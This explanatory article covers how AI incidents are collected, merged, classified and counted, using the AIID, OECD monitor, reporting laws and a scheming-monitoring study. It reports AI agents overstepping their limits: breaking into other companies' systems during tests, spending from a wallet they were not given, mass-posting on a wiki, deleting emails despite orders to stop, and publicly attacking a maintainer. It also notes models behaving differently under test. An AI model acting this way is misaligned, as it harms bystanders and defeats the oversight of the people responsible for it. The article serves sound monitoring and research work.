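# Data pipelines and scoring systems for emerging AI risk signals

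## What is an AI risk signal?

An AI risk signal is a processed indication that a particular risk from AI systems may have appeared, grown or changed, together with a statement of how uncertain that indication is. The raw material is mostly news stories, official filings and test results. To turn these into a signal, someone has to work out which articles describe the same event, classify the type and severity of harm, and compare the number of such events with how much the AI systems are used.

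Drug regulators do similar work when doctors and patients report side effects. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, defines a signal in its *Safety signal* entry as information about an adverse event that a medicine may have caused and that warrants further investigation. An AI risk signal is likewise a reason to investigate, and the investigation may find nothing.

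### Incidents, hazards and records

In May 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published definitions based on harm that others have since built on. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and property includes money and a company's reputation. A developer can cause an incident before anyone uses the system, for instance by infringing copyright while training it. The term *AI hazard* covers events or circumstances involving an AI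 system that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection to which anyone can submit cases, defines incidents differently from the OECD. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), also count "near harm" as an incident, provided that something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a case of near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually isn't. If a fraudster clones a daughter's voice and a bank clerk stops the mother's transfer at the last moment, AIID's editors would record the call as an incident, while under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard, so long as nobody came to harm. The editors also record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

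Legal duties depend on the same boundary. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm already done. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if it does so outside a test and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer must report this within 15 days even if nobody is hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and the disagreement over near misses has continued since then.

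A *report* is one document (an article, a filing, a post) that describes an incident or hazard. A *record* is a database entry meant to gather all the reports of one incident. A second newspaper's story about an incident, or a later lawsuit over it, adds a report but no new incident. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in AIID in October 2025, or more than four reports per incident. The 75 self-driving vehicle incidents they studied averaged between seven and eight reports each. Counting articles would therefore overstate the number of incidents, especially for the subjects journalists cover most.

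The other raw material comes from tests. An *evaluation* is a planned test of an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of evaluation tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 medical questions with a marking key, which lets testers compare systems. Many evaluations are not benchmarks. In red-teaming, for example, people search for ways to make a system misbehave. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), its advantage is that testers can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing.

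### Why counts and scores are not risk

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Perset and Aranda illustrate this with a chemical plant: the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area, because the consequences would be worse. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. If a chatbot gives one user in 10,000 advice that causes a day of illness, and one user in 10 million advice that kills, the expected harm among 100 million users is 10,000 days of illness and 10 deaths. Which risk is greater depends on how many days of illness one considers as bad as a death, which cannot be determined by counting cases.

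An incident count does not measure risk, because it also depends on how much people use the systems and how many incidents reach a database. A benchmark score does not measure risk either, because it is a failure rate on a chosen set of tasks and does not show how often such tasks come up in real use or how much damage a failure does. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) therefore recommends that testers publish an "observed rate" and reserve the word "probability" for calibrated estimates.

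Counts and scores are still evidence about risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes how an analyst might use them by mapping the causal paths from a hazard to a harm, estimating the likelihood and severity of each path, and revising those estimates as benchmark results, red-team findings and incidents come in. The paper covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where past cases are scarce and estimates depend heavily on expert judgement. The same approach applies to more ordinary harms, for which there are more cases to count.

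### From a news story to a warning

Between the raw material and the person who must decide something lie eight stages.

1. **Collect.** Gather reports of harm from the press, official filings and public submissions, and gather the results of evaluations.
2. **Merge.** Put all the reports of one event into one record.
3. **Classify.** Label each record according to a taxonomy, which is a defined set of categories, for instance kinds of harm or kinds of cause.
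4. **Score.** Rate how serious the harm was, usually on an ordered scale such as 1 to 5.
5. **Adjust for exposure.** Divide the harm by the amount of opportunity for it to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The result is a harm rate.
6. **Combine.** Bring the incident figures and the evaluation results together, sometimes in an index, which is one number computed from several measurements by a stated rule.
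7. **Set a trigger.** Decide beforehand what level or change calls for action, and from whom.
8. **Display.** Put the result and its uncertainty into a chart, a table or a written warning.

Working systems do not always follow this order, and few complete every step. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a pipeline that uses language models to classify news events as incidents, hazards or neither, then add details such as severity, and then group similar events. The published method ends with grouping and does not adjust for exposure.

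An invented case shows what each stage adds. A chatbot tells a man on blood thinners that he can safely take large doses of ibuprofen, and he is hospitalized with internal bleeding. Three outlets run the story. Collection yields three reports, and merging combines them into one record so that the database doesn't count the same injury three times. An LLM classifier, a large language model instructed to read reports and assign labels, files the record under harm to health from false information. A severity score of 4 out of 5 distinguishes the case from those in which a bad answer led only to a stomach ache. The next stage adjusts for exposure, here the number of medical conversations with the chatbot. Suppose the database holds 12 such records for this quarter and 6 for the last, while medical conversations rose from 20 million to 50 million. The count has doubled, but the recorded rate has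 fallen from 0.30 to 0.24 per million conversations, and with so few cases even that drop could be chance. Combining adds the results of a benchmark of questions about drug interactions, which the chatbot's newest version fails 9% of the time, up from 4% for the previous version. The health regulator had decided in advance to review the product if failures on this benchmark doubled, so it begins a review. The official in charge sees the harm rate and the benchmark result side by side, each with its margin of error.

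On the incident data alone, nobody would have opened that review.

### Incident data and evaluation data

Incident data is valuable because it records real harm, or at least harm that someone publicly alleges. It also reflects how people actually use a product, which is often not how its makers intended. Sidhu and colleagues' main reason for collecting incidents is that deployment produces failures that tests before release do not anticipate, for instance because attackers find a new trick or customers find a new use.

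Incident data are late and incomplete. For self-driving vehicles, Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days in AIID, even though car crashes are among the most visible AI incidents. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably holds only a subset of the world's incidents and hazards. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that databases built from news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harms. A category with no records may therefore be safe, or journalists may not have covered its harms.

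The database records harm too late to warn of the gravest risks. If someone used an AI system to help start a pandemic, the first record would be the pandemic itself. Near misses could give earlier warning. Mature high-risk industries collect reports of them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

Evaluations can identify a risk before it causes an incident. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. No collection of past incidents could have prompted that decision. Testers also know how many times they ran each test, so they can calculate a rate. Calculating a rate from an incident count requires a denominator, such as the number of conversations or miles driven, which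 usually has to come from another source, if anyone has it.

The weakness of evaluations is that they are artificial. Bengio and colleagues cite two findings that illustrate this. In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. But with that many interactions, a few bad answers would turn up even if the benchmark were an excellent guide. The second finding is stronger evidence. Researchers fine-tuned (further trained) language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models, despite a large difference in behaviour that a safety team would want to know about.

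Unlike cars in a crash test, AI models can increasingly tell a test from real use, and may behave differently when they do. A low failure rate can therefore result partly from the model recognizing the test. Tests also cover only what their designers thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends that benchmark makers acknowledge that a pass does not guarantee safety against untested risks.

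### Who uses risk signals

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 professionals in AI risk and safety from industry, government, civil society and research. They consistently wanted to know which harms are growing in frequency or severity, and which of them bear on their own work. Their decisions differ, though. A regulator must decide whether to investigate a type of product. A safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has limited staff and must choose which danger to test for next. A developer must decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, a decision that already rests partly on evaluations. A researcher may only need to decide whether an apparent trend is solid enough to be worth explaining.

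The consequences of a mistake also depend on who makes it. A researcher who follows a false signal loses a few weeks. A developer who holds back a model because of a false signal loses customers to a less cautious rival, and if a developer ignores a true signal, other people may be harmed. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A doubled failure rate on one benchmark could therefore be enough for a researcher to start work on it and for a regulator to ask the developer some questions, but not nearly enough to take the product off the market.

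## Where do data on AI incidents come from?

An incident enters a database only if somebody notices it, suspects that an AI system was involved and has a reason to tell others. Journalists, companies and users notice different incidents and have different reasons to speak up or keep quiet, so each source has its own gaps.

### Databases built from submissions and news

People submit cases to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a form on its website, usually with a link to a news story. An editor then decides whether the case qualifies and whether it belongs to an existing record. The database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, has featured Incident 1697, about a former police officer in California who used a network of licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing. The report shown there covers his guilty plea, a stage that a case reaches long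 after the conduct.

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) as voluntary, crowdsourced databases whose operators filter public submissions before publishing them. AIAAIC also covers ordinary algorithms and automation, and controversies as well as incidents. Human curators can reject stories that mention AI only for effect, but they can read only a limited number each day. Neither database has much access to the companies that run the systems. Most of AIID's top contributors come from civil society, according to Wei and Heim, so a failure that only the company and one customer saw will usually be missing.

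The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) finds incidents through news coverage rather than submissions. Its source is Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles on the same occurrence into an "event". According to the OECD, AIM takes the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest from a summary. The models then process the individual articles. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard, even if the summary suggested otherwise. Another model uses three articles from prominent outlets to write the title and fill in details such as the type of harm. Finally, the pipeline compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in AIM and merges those that match. The OECD's page gives the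 number of incidents and hazards found as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

This is much faster than manual curation, but AIM includes only what the news covers, and the OECD does not independently verify the articles. The pipeline also stops gathering articles on an event after four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events, so a lawsuit filed a year after an accident may look like a second accident.

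Some of the automatic labels are odd. AIM classified a news story about job cuts at Barclays, a British bank, as an incident. The bank was cutting 5% of its workforce after AI had made some of its work more efficient, and the OECD model's stated rationale was that job losses harm communities. That case might be useful to an economist but not to an engineer looking for malfunctions. In August 2026 AIM also recorded a news story about more than 300 incidents as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026). A chart of AIM records would give the bank's job cuts the same weight as all of those incidents together.

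Good accuracy figures for such a pipeline are hard to find. For the classifier that AIM used until November 2024, the OECD's *Event Registry data* reports a precision of 89% (the share of flagged items that really were incidents) and a recall of 90% (the share of real incidents that it flagged). But 245 of the 339 test examples were incidents, compared with perhaps 1 in 100 AI events in the daily news. If 10 of 1,000 events were incidents, a classifier that caught 9 of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other 990 would raise about 10 false flags, so about half of its flags would be wrong. The OECD's description of the language models that replaced this classifier includes no comparable test.

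### Reporting required by law

Companies know about failures that never make the news, and lawmakers have begun to require them to report some. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, China and the European Union. China's 2023 rules require providers of generative AI to set up a channel for users' complaints and to report illegal content to the government. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

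| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom, and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | No duty to publish individual reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, for example for hiring | Serious incidents | The national market surveillance authority, within 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish individual reports |
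| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest by training computation | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control that injures someone | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; 24 hours where there is imminent danger to life | An anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | A new state office, within 72 hours | Annual reports by that office |

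These duties start at different times. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The AI Act as passed in 2024 also set August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. On that timetable, Article 73 will produce few reports before the end of 2027. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

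Little of this will reach a public database. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, whereas the state's vehicle regulator publishes the collision reports that companies testing self-driving cars must file. The thresholds for reporting are also high. If a chatbot's advice on painkillers puts one man in hospital, the case is worth counting, but it is probably not a critical safety incident under California's definition.

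In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object to New York's law selecting developers by the money and computation used to train a model, because an agent built on a smaller model can also do damage. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a downloadable model usually cannot see what people do with it, so a reporting duty on developers alone will miss incidents involving such models. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. They add that the law gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting.

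### What developers disclose on their own

OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaviour by its models after an embarrassing incident during cybersecurity tests. The models got onto the internet and broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI did not know about the break-ins until Hugging Face told it weeks later, as Martin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*. OpenAI published a full technical report after an investigation with outside advisers.

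In September 2026 OpenAI set out rules for further disclosures. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), a case qualifies even if it harmed nobody and is not part of a pattern, and it can come from any stage between development and public use. That is a far lower threshold than in any of the laws above. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had found or disclosed them only months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one of them, on 26 June, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it to finish its task. OpenAI holds the logs but did not discover the unauthorized payment until September, more than two months later, so journalists have little chance of finding such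 cases sooner.

In the same case, OpenAI could read the model's written reasoning, which included doubts about whether it had permission and then the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Someone who saw only the payment could not have told this apart from a simple mix-up over which wallet to use. To explain an incident involving an agent, an investigator needs a log of its actions, the model version and its instructions, and a list of the tools and permissions it had. The developer or the business running the agent holds all of this, and may be reluctant to share the logs because they may contain customers' private data or company code, or help an attacker or a plaintiff. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines ways to detect loss of control from public sources, also notes that AI companies and governments may lack incentives to share what they know. So public databases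 mostly receive only the outcome, and Wei and Heim find that they often lack the information needed to learn from it.

A developer also chooses what to disclose. In September 2026 outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, a kind of record that few websites keep. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*.

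Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CBS News that OpenAI's process remains "internal and voluntary" (*OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). The 19 cases are therefore those that OpenAI both found and decided to publish. They don't show how often its agents misbehave, and a rival with no published cases may have better-behaved models or may not have looked for any.

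### The Loss of Control Observatory

Users see many AI failures that journalists and companies don't report, and some post screenshots of them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects these through its Loss of Control Observatory. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the observatory's method and first results in *Scheming in the wild*. They looked for *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only in pursuit of unintended goals, so the data include cases such as an agent openly deleting files against instructions.

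The collection ran from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and covered only X, formerly Twitter. The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, included either a term related to scheming or an expression of shock, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. This returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model then screened them, with instructions to keep doubtful cases, and 183,420 remained. Many of these are just posts with a picture that the screening model could not rule out, although the paper's abstract calls them "transcripts".

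A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored each out of 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour for which a mundane explanation is less plausible, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher. Merging duplicates and removing experiments left 698 incidents, of which 516 scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

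The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that had offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. A more typical incident involved an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Most of the harm was limited or reversible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the worst losses, such as deleted databases, may have come from incompetence rather than scheming.

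People reviewed only incidents with high scores, incidents showing behaviour of particular interest, and 14 widely shared cases that might have been counted twice. The total of 698 therefore rests mainly on the judgement of one language model. To test that judgement, two experts scored 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between the model and their consensus. This is encouraging but does not show that the model judges better than an expert, because a consensus is steadier than either person's scores. The researchers also chose this model as the best of nine on the same 52 posts, which inflates its result somewhat.

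**Fabricated posts.** Screenshots are easy to doctor, and links to shared chats, which are much harder to fake, don't cover most of what agents do. The main defence is the scoring prompt, which instructs the model to mark down jokes, memes, scams and advertising, to assess whether the evidence is plausible, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. That should catch lazy fakes, but not careful ones made to look plausible, and the researchers did not routinely contact the people who posted. They accept that some fakes remain and compare their data with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects that nobody can fully verify. A constant share of fakes would not distort the trend, but that share may well rise once rogue agents become a popular subject.

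**Growth in posting.** The collection yielded 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold, from about 31,000 to 53,000. Incidents per screened post therefore roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, which is the fairer figure to quote. Relative to all posts that mention AI with a negative reaction, which grew 1.3-fold, the increase is larger. The paper reports it as 4.2-fold in one place and 3.5-fold in another, and its monthly totals give 3.9-fold. The statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation, but they cannot distinguish between worse behaviour, wider use of agents, and users learning to post better evidence. Several popular coding agents came out during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues leave all three explanations open.

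The size of the recent increase in incidents depends on the starting month. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up 94% from 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's August release. But the count had fallen by almost half by June. July's rate of 9.9 incidents a day was about the same as in the last month of the original study, which had 10.0 a day. The rate then reached a record 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, more than double June's rate but only slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

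The Observatory and the news-based databases miss different kinds of incidents. Most of the Observatory's 2026 cases came from software developers (Eastern Eye, 2026), so failures in hospitals or schools hardly appear. Employees often cannot post their company's transcripts. And when an agent successfully deceives its user, the user has nothing to post, so the project misses some of the covert behaviour it is meant to study. Even so, AIID had captured only a small fraction of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found.

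### Is it worth combining several channels?

Since the sources overlap so little, an obvious remedy is to use several at once. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes requiring companies to report certain incidents, with a voluntary channel for professionals to report the rest and another for the public. It bases this on experience in other industries. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government has moved from voluntary standards towards mandates.

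Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States were reported to the aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Staff of the air traffic organization supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that had already come from elsewhere. The gain in new cases from an extra channel should be larger for AI, because knowledge of incidents is more scattered. A reporting rate of 91% is unlikely, though, because AI incidents can be harder to notice than a distinct physical event like a bird strike. For example, a user may never learn that a chatbot's answer was wrong.

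The main difficulty is that incident reports serve two conflicting purposes. Safety engineers want people to admit mistakes so that others can learn from them, while regulators want to hold someone responsible. People who expect a fine will not volunteer a report. Wei and Heim find that systems serving both purposes are rare, and suggest building a separate system for each. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and other groups.

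Separate systems cost money, and their data can be combined only if they use the same definitions. CSET warns that inconsistent data may be useless for statistics, and Matias and Zhang note that no standards for AI incident reports exist yet. More channels also mean more duplicates, and a new channel raises the count even if the number of incidents stays the same. A duty to report every deleted file would burden a small company that merely uses an AI agent, and most such losses are minor.

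These are reasons to keep the legal duty to report narrow and to make public reporting easy. Mandatory reports are justified where the harm is grave and the company holds the evidence. They are too slow for some emergencies, since the EU allows between 2 and 15 days, while Shaffer Shane and colleagues think responders may need information within hours. Monitoring public posts can sometimes provide it that quickly. Neither channel provides the logs. Transport has investigation boards that establish the causes of serious accidents, and CSET recommends an independent one for AI. Such a board could make public the facts that databases now lack if it had the power to demand logs and a duty to publish its findings.

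## How do scattered reports become one incident record?

A database that draws on several channels will often receive several reports of the same incident, in different words and sometimes with different figures. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reprints two articles about an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where a machine punctured a can of bear repellent. The first headline reports that 54 workers were treated, and the second that 24 were sent to hospital. The second article also gives the total of 54, so a careful reader can see that both describe the same accident, but a program that compared only the headlines might count two.

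*Normalization* turns scattered reports into comparable records, ideally one per incident. It means filtering out irrelevant reports, extracting the same kinds of facts from the rest, grouping reports of the same event, separating any grouped by mistake, and linking every statement to its source.

### Filtering and extracting

Most news about AI doesn't describe an incident. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 2,000 AI-related news reports. Of these, 1,400 had nothing to do with risk, 407 discussed risks in general terms, and only 193 described a concrete incident. Their dataset, also called RiskNet, starts from 683 million news records, far too many for a language model to read, so they first filter the records using a list of more than 100 AI terms. A language model then decides whether each remaining article describes an AI risk and extracts the facts in the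 same pass.

Those facts go into a *schema*, a fixed list of fields filled in the same way for every record. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes a schema of 29 criteria for use across countries and industries. The OECD chose them from 88 candidates and made seven mandatory, including the type of harm, its severity and the connection between the AI system and the incident. Other criteria cover technical details such as the system's inputs and outputs. These fields will mostly be blank in records built from press reports.

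Matching needs far fewer fields. RiskNet passes a report to the matching stage only if it identifies a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and either a date or a place. A story about "a hospital" that had trouble with "an algorithm" could describe many different incidents, so RiskNet sets it aside.

A language model may also fill in a field with information that isn't in any of the articles. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, guard against this by requiring every label to have a word-for-word quotation and the number of the article it comes from. If the quotation doesn't appear in that article, the label is void. A program can check whether the quotation appears there, but not whether it supports the label.

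### Two ways to get the count wrong

Suppose ten reports describe four people harmed by a chatbot's medical advice. Six are about a man in Leeds, including one about the lawsuit he filed two months later. Two are about a woman in Lyon. The last two are each about a different patient in Toronto, and both patients fell ill in the same week.

| What the matching does | Records | Effect on the count |
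|---|---|---|
| Groups all ten reports correctly | 4 | Correct |
| Misses a merge: the lawsuit gets its own record | 5 | 25% too high |
| Makes a wrong merge: the Toronto patients share a record | 3 | 25% too low |
| Makes both mistakes | 4 | Correct total, but the man in Leeds counts twice and one Toronto patient not at all |

Missed merges also distort the dates, since the lawsuit's record is dated two months after the harm. Wrong merges are most likely when incidents resemble each other, such as when the same product fails many people in the same way, so they can hide the repetition that a safety team is looking for.

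### Pooling three databases

Allmendinger and colleagues faced both problems when they combined AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's AIM. Their pipeline has six steps:

1. Join records that share an AIID number or a link to the same article.
2. Have a language model screen the AIM events that neither of the other databases covers, and drop those in which no harm occurred or AI played no part.
3. Form candidate groups from records that are dated within 45 days of each other and have similar titles and summaries. The similarity score rises with the words two texts share, counts rare words more heavily, and runs from 0 to 1. The threshold is only 0.2, so the groups are deliberately loose.
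4. Have a language model split each group into separate incidents.
5. Check for merges that the earlier steps missed. Step 4 may never merge two records from AIID or AIAAIC, because human editors created them. The model instead compares such records in pairs if they look alike, along with groups that the splitting may have cut in two. When it judges a pair to be the same incident, two more runs decide without seeing the first verdict, and the majority wins.
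6. Give each incident the identifier of its human-edited record or, failing that, of its earliest record.

The instructions for step 4 tell the model to keep records separate when unsure, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate "whereas a wrong merge erases an incident." This rule is sensible for an archive, where someone can find and remove duplicates later, but it raises the incident count, most of all for incidents that stay in the news. The 45-day window also raises the count, because it can leave the record of a later lawsuit outside the original incident's candidate group.

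Screening and merging the three databases left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from AIM alone. Earlier in 2026, Mengesha and colleagues had found 9,218 entries labelled as incidents in AIM by itself, more than the combined total here. Even so, some duplicates probably remain. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the labels on 100 incidents with a human coder's and found very high agreement, but none of their five robustness checks tested how reports were grouped into incidents.

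The 1,901 incidents in the paper's subtitle are those involving a company that files reports with the US securities regulator and has filings available from both before and after the incident. The researchers needed both sets of filings to see whether companies had warned investors of the risk. This subset is a poor sample of AI incidents in general. Malicious use makes up 43% of the full 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, largely because many reports of scams and deepfakes name no company that provided or deployed the AI.

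### How accurate is automatic matching?

RiskNet's best-known figures come from a test on 2,000 AI-related articles that three people had labelled. The language model identified articles describing an AI risk with a precision of 0.955 (few false flags) and a recall of 0.972 (few misses).

That test covers one step in the middle of the pipeline. Its articles were already known to be about AI, so it does not count those the keyword filter had discarded. In a separate test on reports from AIID and AIAAIC, the filter kept 95.6%. The model was also worse at telling concrete incidents from general discussion than at recognizing a risk, and it found only 76% of the reports of concrete incidents. If both rates held for the whole collection, about 73% of such reports would reach the matching stage. None of these tests measures whether the articles are true.

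RiskNet matches reports in two stages. It first converts each report's text and its extracted facts into two separate *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and retrieves the report's 150 nearest neighbours by each embedding. A second model, trained on the groupings in AIID and AIAAIC, then predicts whether the report and each neighbour describe the same incident.

These judgements are much weaker. Only 50.6% of the pairs that the model labelled as the same incident were true matches, and it found 82.2% of all true matches. Its reported accuracy was 96.3%, but a model that labelled every pair "different" would have scored about 96.2%, because only about 4% of the test pairs were true matches.

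With so many false matches, the rule for combining pairs matters a great deal. In an early experiment, Zhang and colleagues let matches chain together, so if report A matched B and B matched C, all three became one incident. This produced a single "incident" of more than 260,000 reports, nearly as many as the 264,776 in the final dataset. They now add a report to a group only if it matches every report already there.

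The stricter rule prevents such chains, but a single missed match can now split an incident. An incident with six reports has 15 pairs. If the model recognized each true pair with a probability of 0.822, independently of the others, it would find all 15 only about 5% of the time. Its errors are surely not independent, so the real figure should be higher, but incidents with many reports are still the most likely to be split.

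In the final test, RiskNet produced 476 groups for 351 incidents, 36% too many. The overlap between the true incidents and their best-matching groups was good, at 0.895 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so many of the extra groups were probably fragments of incidents. The full dataset contains 54,386 groups. At the same rate of splitting, they would represent about 40,000 incidents, but the rate may well differ because about two thirds of the reports come from a commercial collection of Chinese news, and the matching test used only AIID and AIAAIC.

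### Helping an editor find the right record

Matching is easier when a person makes the final decision. Russo and colleagues built a tool that compares a new report with every incident in AIID and shows the editor the closest ones. They used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents and held back 475 reports for testing. The best model, a small one that compares embeddings, placed the right incident among its first ten suggestions for 99.0% of the test reports and among its first three for 98.2%. A traditional search method based on shared words placed it among the first three for 58.4%. The best model reached only 77.2% when given titles without the full text.

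These results are excellent, but the task was narrower than the one an editor faces. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so a correct match always existed. AIID then held four to five reports per incident, so roughly one report in five must have been the first about its incident. For such a report, the tool still offers ten suggestions, all of them wrong, and the experiment does not measure how often an editor would accept one. The tool is useful for narrowing a search, but it can't yet decide when to open a new record, which is the decision that determines the incident count.

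### Records that cover many harms

Even with perfect matching, some entries are *composite records*, which cover many separate harms, usually because the underlying article does. Mengesha and colleagues encountered such records when they searched AIID for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. A language model found two matching records for 2024, with one case each. For 2025 it found 12 records, which it estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

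Six of the 12 were individual cases, and three described safety tests. The other three were composites: a warning from the American Psychological Association, an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms, and a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The last two account for nearly all of the total. The OpenAI figure also measures something different, since a user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts may have received a good answer.

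In AIM, the same search found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent tenfold increase. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. These are too few cases to show a trend.

The AIM entry of 29 August 2026 on the Loss of Control Observatory's monthly total shows how a summary of many cases can be recorded as one incident. The OECD publishes the language model's reason for each label, and the reason for labelling this story an incident includes "multiple realized harms". The other options were a hazard and several kinds of irrelevant story, and none of the options fits a summary of 300 incidents well. The entry also has one set of labels for all the cases, psychological harm and harm to the public interest, but no single label or severity score could describe such varied cases. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is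 lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Observatory's cases include an agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place.

The pooled dataset can also count a round-up article as one incident. The model has instructions to keep round-ups separate from individual events, which prevents wrong merges, but a round-up that reports real harm can still pass the screening.

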